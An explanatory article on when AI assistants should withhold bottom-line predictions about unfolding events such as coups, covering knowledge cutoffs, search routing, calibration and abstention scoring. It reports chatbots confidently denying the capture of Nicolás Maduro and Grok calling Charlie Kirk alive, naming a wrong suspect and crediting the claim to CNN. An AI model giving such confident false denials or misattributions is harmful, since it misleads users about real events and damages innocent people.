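# When AI assistants should decline bottom-line predictions about unfolding events

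## What it means to decline a bottom-line prediction

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models and can often search the web. People sometimes ask them about unfolding events, which are events whose outcome is not settled and about which reports are still arriving and changing, such as a disputed vote count or a coup in its first day. A bottom-line prediction is a single verdict on how such an event will end, for instance "the coup will fail". An assistant that declines to give one can still tell the user a great deal, and most of the design problem is deciding what to tell them.

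### One question, five replies

Suppose soldiers announced on a country's state television six hours ago that they had removed the president. A user asks an assistant, "Will the president stay in office?" The assistant could reply in at least five ways.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "No. The army has taken over and the president is finished." |
| Bare refusal | "I can't make predictions about political events." |
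| False denial | "There has been no coup. The president is in office as normal." |
| Probability forecast | "I put the chance that the president is still in office a week from now at about 60%." |
| Signpost answer | "Soldiers announced a takeover this morning, and a minister says loyal troops have stopped it. I can't confirm where the president is. He may keep power, lose it, or face a stand-off. A live appearance by him, or the presidential guard taking a side, would tell you more than either statement." |

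The verdict is the bottom-line prediction. It answers the question the user asked, but doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

An assistant abstains when it declines to give the answer asked for, whether or not it offers something else instead. The bare refusal and the signpost answer are both abstentions. The refusal offers nothing else, while the signpost answer sets out what is known, what is not, the possible outcomes, and the signposts that would tell those outcomes apart. A signpost is an observable development that would make one outcome clearly more or less likely.

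Because they had no record of certain real events, models have falsely denied that those events happened. Such a denial can sound as cautious as a refusal, but it is a false statement about the past.

A probability forecast gives the chance of an outcome. It commits the assistant to a claim that others can check later and, unlike a verdict, shows the user how uncertain the outcome is.

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may answer or abstain on each question. A system's coverage is the share of questions it answers, so an assistant that gave verdicts on 30 of 100 questions about coups and abstained on the rest would have a coverage of 30%. A system that answers only when its confidence is high will usually get a larger share of its answers right, but it will answer fewer questions.

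Some companies already withhold AI answers to a whole class of questions. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google switches off its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, for certain news queries, particularly on breaking or developing stories. It shows a row of original news reports instead. During the Iran war, UK users who searched for the latest news got no overview, while those who searched for background could get one.

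### Three questions in one

A useful answer to "Will the president survive this?" has to cover what has happened and what is happening now, as well as what will happen. The evidence for each differs in quality.

The Financial Express' *Benin government says armed forces foil coup attempt* reports that at least eight soldiers appeared on Benin's state television on a Sunday morning in December 2025. They announced that a military committee under Colonel Tigri Pascal had taken over, was suspending the constitution and was closing the borders. The foreign minister told Reuters that "a small group" of soldiers was involved, and a few hours after the broadcast the interior minister declared that the armed forces had thwarted the attempt. By then an assistant could have reported with complete confidence that the broadcast took place and who had claimed what, but not whether the soldiers held power.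 *Benin coup attempt exposes Nigeria's waning power* (Jamiu, 2025) quotes their announcement that President Patrice Talon had been "removed from office". An assistant that repeated this as fact would have presented one side's claim as established. The army put the coup down within hours, with help from Nigeria and France.

Questions about the present have answers, but sometimes nobody outside the event can find them. When young soldiers mutinied in Niger's capital in August 2026, state television showed captured men and announced that the security forces had gradually regained control. The news agency AP (2026) reported that the whereabouts of the country's military leader, Abdourahamane Tchiani, were unclear and that it could not independently confirm full control of the base where the mutineers had camped. An analyst told the agency that loyalist forces had the advantage there. More troops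 were heading for the capital, and he could not tell which side they meant to join. An assistant can report all of this and name the source of each claim.

The future is different because the fact does not exist yet. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide dataset of coups, count an attempt as successful only if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. By that rule, nobody can record a success six hours in, however complete the takeover looks, though a failure may become clear much sooner. Unlike the rule, the user's question sets no time frame, since it doesn't give a date on which the president must still be in office.

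Coup attempts that begin in similar ways can have opposite outcomes. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* recounts that, a week before the events in Benin, senior officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and in effect annulled an election. An assistant that habitually predicted that the president would stay in office would have been right about Benin but wrong about Guinea-Bissau.

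The case for holding back applies only to the question about the future. If the assistant replies "it is too early to say" and stops, it also withholds facts it could have established: that soldiers made an announcement, that the government disputes it, and that the soldiers have declared the borders closed. Someone in the capital deciding whether to drive to the airport may need those facts more than any prediction.

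### Knowledge cutoff and web search

How much an assistant can establish depends on where its information comes from. A model learns from text collected up to some point, and its knowledge cutoff is the date after which that text contains little or nothing. Suppose a model with a June 2025 cutoff had to name the presidents of Benin and Guinea-Bissau from memory in mid-December of that year. It would correctly name Talon for Benin, where the coup had failed, but wrongly name Embaló for Guinea-Bissau. It would give both answers with equal confidence, because nothing in its memory marks either one as out of date.

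Web search is the usual remedy. The assistant turns the user's question into search terms, a search engine returns pages, and the model writes its reply from those pages and its training. With search, a model asked about Guinea-Bissau would find reports of the takeover and could correct itself. But search does not remove every error. The BBC and European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists out-of-date information and wrong chronology among the faults that assistants need to fix. Both are easy to make during a coup, because a search six hours in can return the soldiers' morning announcement alongside the minister's later denial, and their order matters.

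Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports a test of six commercial chatbots on 2,100 same-day news questions in six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but accuracy was lower in Hindi and fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. The problem with false premises matters during unfolding events, because a user who has seen only the soldiers' broadcast may ask why the president resigned when in fact he hasn't. The high scores were also for multiple-choice questions, and users rarely supply a list of possible answers.

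### Calibration and base rates

When an assistant forecasts events instead of reporting them, the standard is calibration, the match between stated chances and how often the outcomes occur. If an assistant gives a 70% chance to each of 100 different outcomes, about 70 of them should come true. It was overconfident if only 50 do and underconfident if 90 do. If it gives a president a 70% chance of staying in power and the president falls, that one event does not prove the forecast was bad, since such forecasts should fail three times in ten. Calibration also has a looser sense that covers ordinary statements. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's model Claude should behave, asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has.

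A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases. There are good counts for coups, including data compiled by a team that John Chin of Carnegie Mellon University leads, which ADF's *Malagasy Upheaval Shows Coup Problem Is Continental* (2025) describes. Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel* gives the figures. Of 601 coup attempts worldwide since 1946, 299 succeeded, and of 225 in Africa, 111 succeeded. The success rate is almost exactly half in both cases.

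A forecaster could reach the 60% in the sample forecast by starting from the failure rate of past coup attempts. Half of all attempts fail, so before looking at any details, the forecaster would put the president's chance of staying in power at about 50%. A minister is still speaking for the government, which counts somewhat in the president's favour, so the forecaster raises the estimate to 60%. The size of that increase is a judgement, and so is the choice of past cases. The count of 601 includes every kind of attempt, and those in which soldiers reached a television studio may have succeeded at a different rate.

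Base rates also show why calibration is not enough. An assistant that gave every coup attempt since 1946 a 50% chance of success would have been almost perfectly calibrated. But it would have given the same number for Benin as for Guinea-Bissau, so users would have learned nothing specific to either country. A forecast is more useful than the base rate only if the assistant can read the early reports well enough to move the number in the right direction.

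### How many people get news this way

The Pew Research Center found that 15% of US adults got news from AI chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Another 20% did so rarely and 65% never. Worldwide, the Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% between 2025 and 2026. The figure was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* notes that the same survey showed no rise in the UK or the US, which seems to conflict with Pew's result. However, the Reuters Institute asked about use in a given week, while Pew asked about habit, and Pew's poll is more recent.

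Few people turn to a chatbot first when news breaks. In a 2025 Pew poll described in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% of US adults did, while 28% went first to a search engine. In October, Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of Americans were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. Far more people see AI-written answers without seeking them out. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes.

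Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 72% of people who used AI for news across nine countries trusted the answers. Yet 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots told Pew that they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. The Reuters Institute found that the most common use is asking follow-up questions, which 42% of users do, while 35% ask for the latest news. Its list of uses doesn't include predictions, so it remains unknown how often people ask an assistant how an event will end.

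### The dispute over forecasts

The argument against bottom-line predictions starts with how many people an assistant reaches. A commentator who wrongly calls a coup misleads one audience, and other commentators may disagree, but an assistant may give the same wrong call to everyone who asks. Anthropic's constitution makes the general point that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Readers may also miss the error. In the Reuters Institute's data from 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, which is fewer than half of the chatbot users. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's rules for its models, recommends limiting the damage from mistakes by expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they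 need to decide for themselves.

Defenders of forecasts reply that people have to decide anyway. An aid organisation with staff in the capital must choose tonight whether to move them, and it could reasonably act differently if the government had a 60% chance of falling rather than a 10% chance. With a list of signposts, it would know what to watch but not how worried to be in the meantime, and if the assistant withholds a well-founded estimate, the organisation must rely on a worse guess of its own. Anthropic's constitution supports this side as well. It condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague or non-committal answers given to avoid controversy or placate people, and it adds that concern for Claude's influence does not mean Claude will never share its views.

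The two positions are closer than they first appear, because most of the arguments against verdicts don't apply to probabilities. "The president is finished" misleads by hiding doubt that "60%" makes explicit. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether an assistant's estimate six hours into an event is any better than the base rate, and whether readers take 60% as a yes. The first answer can change with each generation of models, so a rule written for models that forecast poorly may not suit better ones.

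Whoever is right about when an assistant should decline to predict, honesty limits how it may do so. Anthropic allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself and still count as honest, so Claude may say "I would rather not put a number on this". But if Claude's own estimate from the available evidence is 90%, saying "nobody can know" would be dishonest.

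## Establishing what has already happened

An assistant that is wrong about how far an event has got can't say anything useful about how it will end. Six steps, in this order, establish the facts first:

1. Check today's date. A model that supposes it is still 2025 will describe a 2026 election as upcoming after the votes are in.
2. Recognise that the question may concern something that happened after the knowledge cutoff. A model that misses this treats its memory as a complete record and denies whatever isn't there.
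3. Search the web before confirming or denying the event. Without a search, the assistant can admit that its memory is old but can't tell the user anything new.
4. Compare the times of the reports. An assistant that doesn't may present the soldiers' morning announcement as the latest news hours after a minister contradicted it.
5. Attribute each contested fact to whoever asserts it. Otherwise a claim by one side, or a rumour, reaches the user as the assistant's own finding.
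6. State when the last check took place. A user who rereads the answer in the evening otherwise can't tell that it describes the morning.

When an assistant skips an early step, the later ones usually fail too. An assistant that doesn't know the date has no reason to suspect that its memory is out of date, and so no reason to search. In January 2026, two widely used AI products denied that a major news event had happened, though a search would have confirmed it.

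### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces attacked Caracas on January 3, 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, the executive editor of WIRED, asked AI assistants about the raid. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and blamed the supposed confusion on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Barrett consulted, recounts the exchange in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity, an AI search engine, rejected the premise of the question and suggested that such claims came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

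Perplexity's reply described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which was true. Comparing that phrase with the date of the question would have shown that the information predated the raid. The correct conclusion was that Perplexity had no information about January, but its reply was that nothing had happened.

WIRED called such errors "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the error came from how the system decided whether to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so companies use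 automatic routing to decide which questions need it, and they don't disclose how the routing works. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which may have led it to use less computing power on the answer.

Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from Barrett and thought OpenAI had already patched the problem, but the retest can't show whether it had or whether the routing was erratic. Either way, ChatGPT could have found the truth and didn't look. CJR calls that a "product defect", which seems right because users can't see when the routing has failed, and a general warning about cutoffs doesn't tell them.

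### Why an unfamiliar event looks false

A knowledge cutoff explains why a model has no record of a raid, but not why it outputs a denial instead of a statement that it lacks the information.

Language models sometimes deny real events partly because they produce text that is probable given what they learned. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State told CBS News that their output is based on how likely an event is, not on fact-checking or reporting from the scene. A raid that seizes a foreign president is very unlikely in any given week, so a model with no report of one will tend to deny that it happened.

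Older knowledge can also lead a model to deny a recent event. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic's instructions for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. Without this statement, the model would deny that he was president, partly because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and the true claim resembled that false one. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so seven months of text from after the inauguration were evidently not enough to outweigh the older text.

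Models can also keep writing as if it were the year their training data ended, even when the prompt states a different one. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the most likely next verb was in the past tense. They repeated this for other years and took the first year in which present and future verbs outweighed past ones as the model's implied current year. Across 13 models, this was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data. The researchers then stated a different year in the prompt. The models gave the new year 94.6% of the time when asked directly what year it was, but the year implied by their verbs changed to match only 1.7% of the time.

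These were small open models, and verb choice is only indirect evidence of how a model judges news. Still, the result suggests that a model can state today's date correctly and go on writing as if its training data had ended yesterday. A model given the date therefore also has to work out how many months it is missing, and treat unfamiliar events from those months as unknown rather than false.

That calculation depends on the stated cutoff, which is often wrong. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that best matches a model's knowledge. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model matched versions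 from 2019 best. The researchers traced such gaps to the large amount of old text in new copies of the web and to filters meant to remove duplicates, which miss copies with small differences. Training data may therefore contain many old versions of a page and few recent ones. After a coup, it would contain years of pages that name the old president and only a few weeks of pages that name the new one.

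Tests with news questions had similar results. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about events of the previous five years to find the dates at which accuracy dropped. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the cutoff for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's accuracy fell on questions about events from September 2023 onward, and when asked for its cutoff it answered September 2021. Its instructions were to admit ignorance, but it declined only 32% of the questions about events after the drop and got most of the others wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 had a partial drop at February 2023 and a steep one at December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025.

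A model's effective cutoff can also vary by subject. Pęzik and colleagues put the cutoff of Llama 3.3 at about October 2023. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on dated facts about the US economy and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Both results can be right, because a model may have learned the headlines of 2023 without learning that year's monthly price figures. The effective cutoff may well be earlier for events in countries that get little coverage than for US headlines.

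Models are also unreliable at reporting what they know. GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions about economic facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. Llama 3.3 claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023, although its accuracy had fallen to chance for facts from more than a year earlier. An assistant should therefore search whenever a question concerns an officeholder, a conflict, a vote or anything else that can change, even if it seems to know the answer.

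Companies try to compensate through the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. In July 2024 Anthropic used it to instruct Claude Opus 3 to answer questions about events after August 2023 as a well-informed person from that month would. Such a person might be astonished by news of a raid on Caracas but would have no grounds to deny it. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's own apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation. These prompts don't apply to Claude's API, so developers who build on it should supply the date themselves.

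A wrong date in the prompt can also do harm. On OpenAI's developer forum, users in the thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* complained that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff and would not confirm later facts. One of them had gotten it to give news up to June 2025 without a web search.

### Conflicting and false reports

Search gives an AI assistant information newer than its training data, but it also brings in early reports, many of which are wrong. On September 10, 2025, a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. CBS News found a dozen posts from the next day in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, said that Kirk was alive. Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* describes another case, in which Grok acknowledged that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed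 the death but still called it a "meme".

Grok also wrote that reports of the death "remain conflicting" after officials had confirmed it. An assistant that still attributes a fact to conflicting reports after it has been settled misleads people as surely as one that takes a side too early.

CBS found 10 posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect before the authorities had released a name. According to NDTV's *From 'Still Alive' To 'Satirical'* (2025), Grok credited one false identification to CNN and The New York Times. The man it named was a retired banker in Toronto. A false attribution does more damage than no attribution because it makes a rumour seem as credible as a report from a newsroom that never published it. Before an assistant writes "CNN reports", it should have found the claim on a CNN page in its search results.

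Abels, Briceño and Tuquero (2025), journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, handled the same uncertainty well. They wrote that "as of late afternoon Sept. 11" the authorities had no one in custody and had not released a suspect's name. That sentence stayed true after the arrest because it included a time. An assistant can also include times in its statements, and should distinguish when a source observed something from when an article appeared, because an evening article may repeat a claim from the morning.

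The earliest evidence of an event can be the least reliable. After the raid on Caracas, fake pictures of Maduro's capture circulated. EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* describes how journalists exposed them hours before the White House released a real photograph. An assistant that took a fake picture as proof would have been right about the capture only by luck. It was reasonable to doubt the pictures, but by then established news organisations had reported the raid itself.

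### How accurate the assistants are when they search

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues give the full results of the Stanford-led test of six chatbots in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). From February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected each day's top stories from six BBC services: US and Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned each service's daily stories into 25 five-option questions about details such as a figure, a quotation or a place. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions with its own web search switched on.

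The researchers also altered some of the US and Canada questions so that each contained one false detail, and asked each of four chatbots 100 of these. A chatbot passed if it rejected the false premise or recovered the true facts.

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct when the premise was false | False premises it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
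| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

On one day in April, the researchers asked questions with and without the answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 71% without them. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell the least (11 points) and GPT-4o mini's fell the most (22 points).

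The chatbots were 79.3% accurate on Hindi questions, against 88.9% to 91.3% on questions from the other five BBC services. They read and wrote Hindi well, but their searches often returned English pages with different details. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot found an English industry site and answered 10%, but the figure in the BBC Hindi article was 7%. The BBC's Hindi service carries more local stories, which are harder to find, and the researchers sent every query from the United States, which may have widened the gap. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within about two and a half points of English. Even so, searching in the local language is a sensible precaution when an event is unfolding abroad.

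Retrieval problems made up 71.5% of the 1,497 errors. In 38.8% of errors the chatbot found no sufficiently relevant page, and in 32.7% it found a page on the same subject with different details. It misread the right page in only 3.3%. In 8.2% it found evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning, much as Grok did when it called Kirk's death a meme.

Turning off search lowered the chatbots' accuracy on the US and Canada questions by between 31 percentage points (GPT-5) and 46 (Grok 4). Without it, they still got 51% to 61% right, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a problem for users because an assistant that skips the search will be right often enough to seem reliable.

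False premises reduced accuracy the most. One altered question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave 53% but credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform, so a chatbot that found the number but ignored its source failed. The four chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% on ordinary questions to 19–70% on those with false premises, and GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

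Noticing a false premise and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. Grok 4 noticed fewer false premises than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but its searches often turned up the correct facts anyway. Claude noticed most of them but then often chose a wrong answer. Suzgun and colleagues point out that a chatbot that flags the premise at least warns the user, even if the rest of its answer is wrong. They think the chatbots took the user's version of events as given and searched for material to fit it. If so, neutral search terms should help. A search for "Benin president" will find what happened, while "why did Talon resign" steers the search toward a resignation that never took place. The researchers tested only in English and wrote the false details on purpose, so ordinary users' mistakes may mislead chatbots less often.

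Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed. The larger limitation is that the audit tested settled details from well-indexed BBC reports, not open outcomes. Every ordinary question had one correct answer in an article that was already online. High scores are a reason to trust an assistant on what a minister announced this morning, but they are weak evidence that it can tell who controls the capital when reports disagree, and no evidence that it can predict who will control it next week.

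### Search and questions without an answer

Search can also make an assistant less likely to say that a question has no answer yet. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions concerned future events or unsolved problems, some rested on false premises, and others left out necessary information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Nine models answered the questions with and without a Wikipedia search tool. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which the models correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

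One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of that fall. With search, its abstention rate on future events and unsolved problems dropped from 80.5% to 35.6%, while the other eight models averaged about 63% with or without it. So searching did not make most of the models more likely to invent an answer about the future. Abstention fell more consistently on questions that left something out, from an average of 27.7% to 22.0%. An example of such a question is "Will the president stay in office?", which gives no date.

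Whether the models abstained depended more on what the search returned than on whether they searched. The six models in this comparison abstained on 89% to 99% of the unanswerable questions when every relevant document indicated that the question had no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when every relevant document seemed to supply one. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that the searches found indicated that the question had no answer. Coverage of an unfolding coup is probably imbalanced in the same way, because ministers, plotters and commentators all say how it will end, while few people publish articles saying that nobody knows.

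Searching longer doesn't solve this problem. As OpenAI's o4-mini searched more, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention on unanswerable ones kept getting worse. Telling six models that abstaining was a valid response worked better. It raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, saw a similar trade-off in commercial products in 2025. According to NDTV, the company found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics nearly twice as often as a year earlier, and attributed this largely to their growing tendency to answer everything.

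An assistant should not treat predictions it finds in a search as an answer. If ten writers predict that a coup will fail, the assistant knows what they expect but still doesn't know how the coup will end.

### A corrected reply

Suppose that on the afternoon of January 3, 2026, someone asks, "Has the US really captured Maduro?", and the model's training data ends in September 2024. After a search, the assistant could reply:

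> "Yes, according to Reuters, AP and The New York Times, US forces attacked Caracas today and captured Nicolás Maduro. My training data stops in 2024, so I'm relying on their reports. Some pictures of the capture are fake, and I haven't found an official photograph of him in custody. I last checked at 3 p.m. Caracas time."

The reply gives the answer first and mentions the cutoff only to explain where the information comes from. It doesn't suggest that the user has fallen for a rumour. It is firm about the capture, which several news organisations have reported, and cautious about the pictures.

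If the search finds nothing, the assistant should say so and give the time: "I found no report of this as of 3 p.m., though news organisations may not have published anything yet." If the search finds reliable reports that contradict the user, such as coverage of a live appearance by Maduro that afternoon, the assistant should name them and correct the premise.

An assistant that cannot search has less to offer, but it can still avoid a false denial:

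> "I can't confirm that. I have no record of it, but my training data ends in September 2024 and I can't search the web here, so it may have happened since. Reuters or AP will have the latest reports."

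## Setting the threshold for a verdict

An assistant that has established the facts of a coup may also have a view on how it will end, and must decide whether it is confident enough in that view to state it as a verdict. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with machines that sorted characters or images and could pass doubtful cases to a person. Much of the later work on selective prediction starts from a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970.

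### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct verdict results in a loss of 0, a wrong one in a loss of 1, and abstaining in a fixed loss of d, a number between 0 and 1 that represents what the user loses by getting no verdict. If the assistant's confidence in its verdict is p, the verdict will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is also 1 − p. Giving the verdict has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 1 − p is less than d, or equivalently, when p is greater than 1 − d.

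If d = 0.2, the threshold is 80%. Suppose that six hours into a coup, an assistant is 60% confident that the president will stay in office. Saying "he will stay" has an expected loss of 0.4, twice the loss from abstaining, so the assistant should abstain. At 90% confidence the expected loss would be 0.1, and it should answer. A verdict at 60% makes sense only if the loss from abstaining is greater than 0.4. If d is above 0.5, the assistant never abstains on a yes-or-no question, because one of the two outcomes always has at least an even chance.

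*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same cost of 0.2 to point out how little information the rule needs. The system gives one verdict when the chance of an outcome is above 80%, the opposite verdict when it is below 20%, and none in between, so it doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%. This helps a designer whose system can't produce exact probabilities, but a user who hears "he will stay" can't tell whether the chance is just above 80% or close to 100%.

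Wrong verdicts about a coup are rarely equally harmful. Someone wrongly told that the president will stay may remain in a city where fighting is about to start, while someone wrongly told that he will fall may only waste a plane ticket. Suppose the false reassurance has a harm of 4, the false alarm has a harm of 1, and d, the harm of declining, is still 0.2. If f is the chance that the president falls, "he will stay" has an expected harm of 4f, which is below 0.2 only when f is under 5%. "He will fall" has an expected harm of 1 − f, which is below 0.2 only when f is over 80%. The assistant therefore needs more than 95% confidence to reassure and more than 80% to warn. In general, the threshold for each verdict is 1 − d/h, where h is the harm of getting that verdict wrong.

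These harms differ between a resident of the capital and a reader abroad, and the assistant often doesn't know which of them is asking. They should also include harms to society, such as millions of people hearing the same wrong prediction. Designers who can't agree on d can instead set the highest acceptable error rate among the questions answered, then have the assistant answer as many as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this approach.

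### Coverage and error

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a selective system as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that decides whether to release it. The error rate is the share of released answers that are wrong, so abstaining lowers coverage but doesn't count as an error.

Suppose an assistant with perfectly calibrated confidence receives 100 questions about coups. It is 95% confident on 20 of them, 85% confident on 40, and 60% confident on the other 40. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold, with total penalties for d = 0.2.

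| Questions it answers | Coverage | Error among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20 |
| Those at 95% | 20% | 5% | 17 |
| Those at 85% or more | 60% | 12% | 15 |
| All | 100% | 23% | 23 |

Plotting the error rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Choosing d selects a point on that curve, and here Chow's 80% threshold gives the row with the lowest total loss. A designer who required a 5% error rate would have to make the assistant decline 80 of the 100 questions. A better forecaster would make fewer errors at every level of coverage, but changing the threshold only moves the assistant along its existing curve.

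El-Yaniv and Wiener were especially interested in the end of the curve where there are no errors. If the correct rule for classifying cases belongs to a known, finite list, a system can guarantee zero errors by answering only when every rule consistent with past examples gives the same answer. For infinite families of rules, even simple ones that draw a straight line between two classes, they found cases where only a system that never answers can guarantee zero errors. Similarly, a company that tolerates no wrong verdicts about coups may need an assistant that never gives a verdict on them.

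### A scoring rule for language models

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for abstaining.

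They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t). At confidence p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at 90%.

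This is Chow's rule in different units. Subtracting each of Chow's losses from 1 gives a score of 1 for a correct verdict, 1 − d for abstaining, and 0 for an error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a follow-up by Kalai's team, uses this version, with t points for abstaining. With d = 0.2, t is 0.8 and the equivalent penalty for an error is 4 points, so the 60% verdict on the president has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.6, or −1.

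The follow-up also shows how much the choice of score can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, with 20.6% of questions right compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 97.4% of the questions and got 79% of those answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% and got 57% wrong. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score about -56 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about -5, both worse than the zero they would get by never answering.

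Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which depends on the application and the user. They argue that a stated threshold, even an arbitrary one, at least lets everyone grade the same way. They also call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" incomplete. This gap is serious for unfolding events because the scheme has no way to score the reply "60%".

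### What a probability adds

An assistant that is too unsure to give a verdict may still have a useful probability. Chow's rule compares a verdict with abstention and doesn't cover a forecast, but the Brier score does. Count the president's survival as 1 and his fall as 0. If the true chance of survival is p and the assistant states q, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

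No forecaster can avoid the p(1 − p) term, and (q − p)² is the extra loss from stating the wrong chance. If the true chance is 60%, the expected score (lower is better) is 0.24 for a forecast of 60%, 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, and 0.33 for a forecast of 90%.

When an assistant declines to give a forecast, its user still has some belief about the outcome. Suppose a coup has a 60% chance of success, and a user who gets no forecast assumes 50%, the historical success rate of coups. Any forecast between 50% and 70% would be more accurate than the user's assumption, while a forecast off by more than ten points would be less accurate.

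In this example, stating the correct 60% improves on silence by only 0.01, while an overconfident 90% is 0.08 worse than silence. An assistant that is often overconfident may do more harm than good by giving numbers on events that are close to even. When the true chance is 90%, an accurate forecast scores 0.09 against 0.25 for silence, so withholding it loses much more. Assistants' forecasting records show whether they are accurate enough to achieve these gains.

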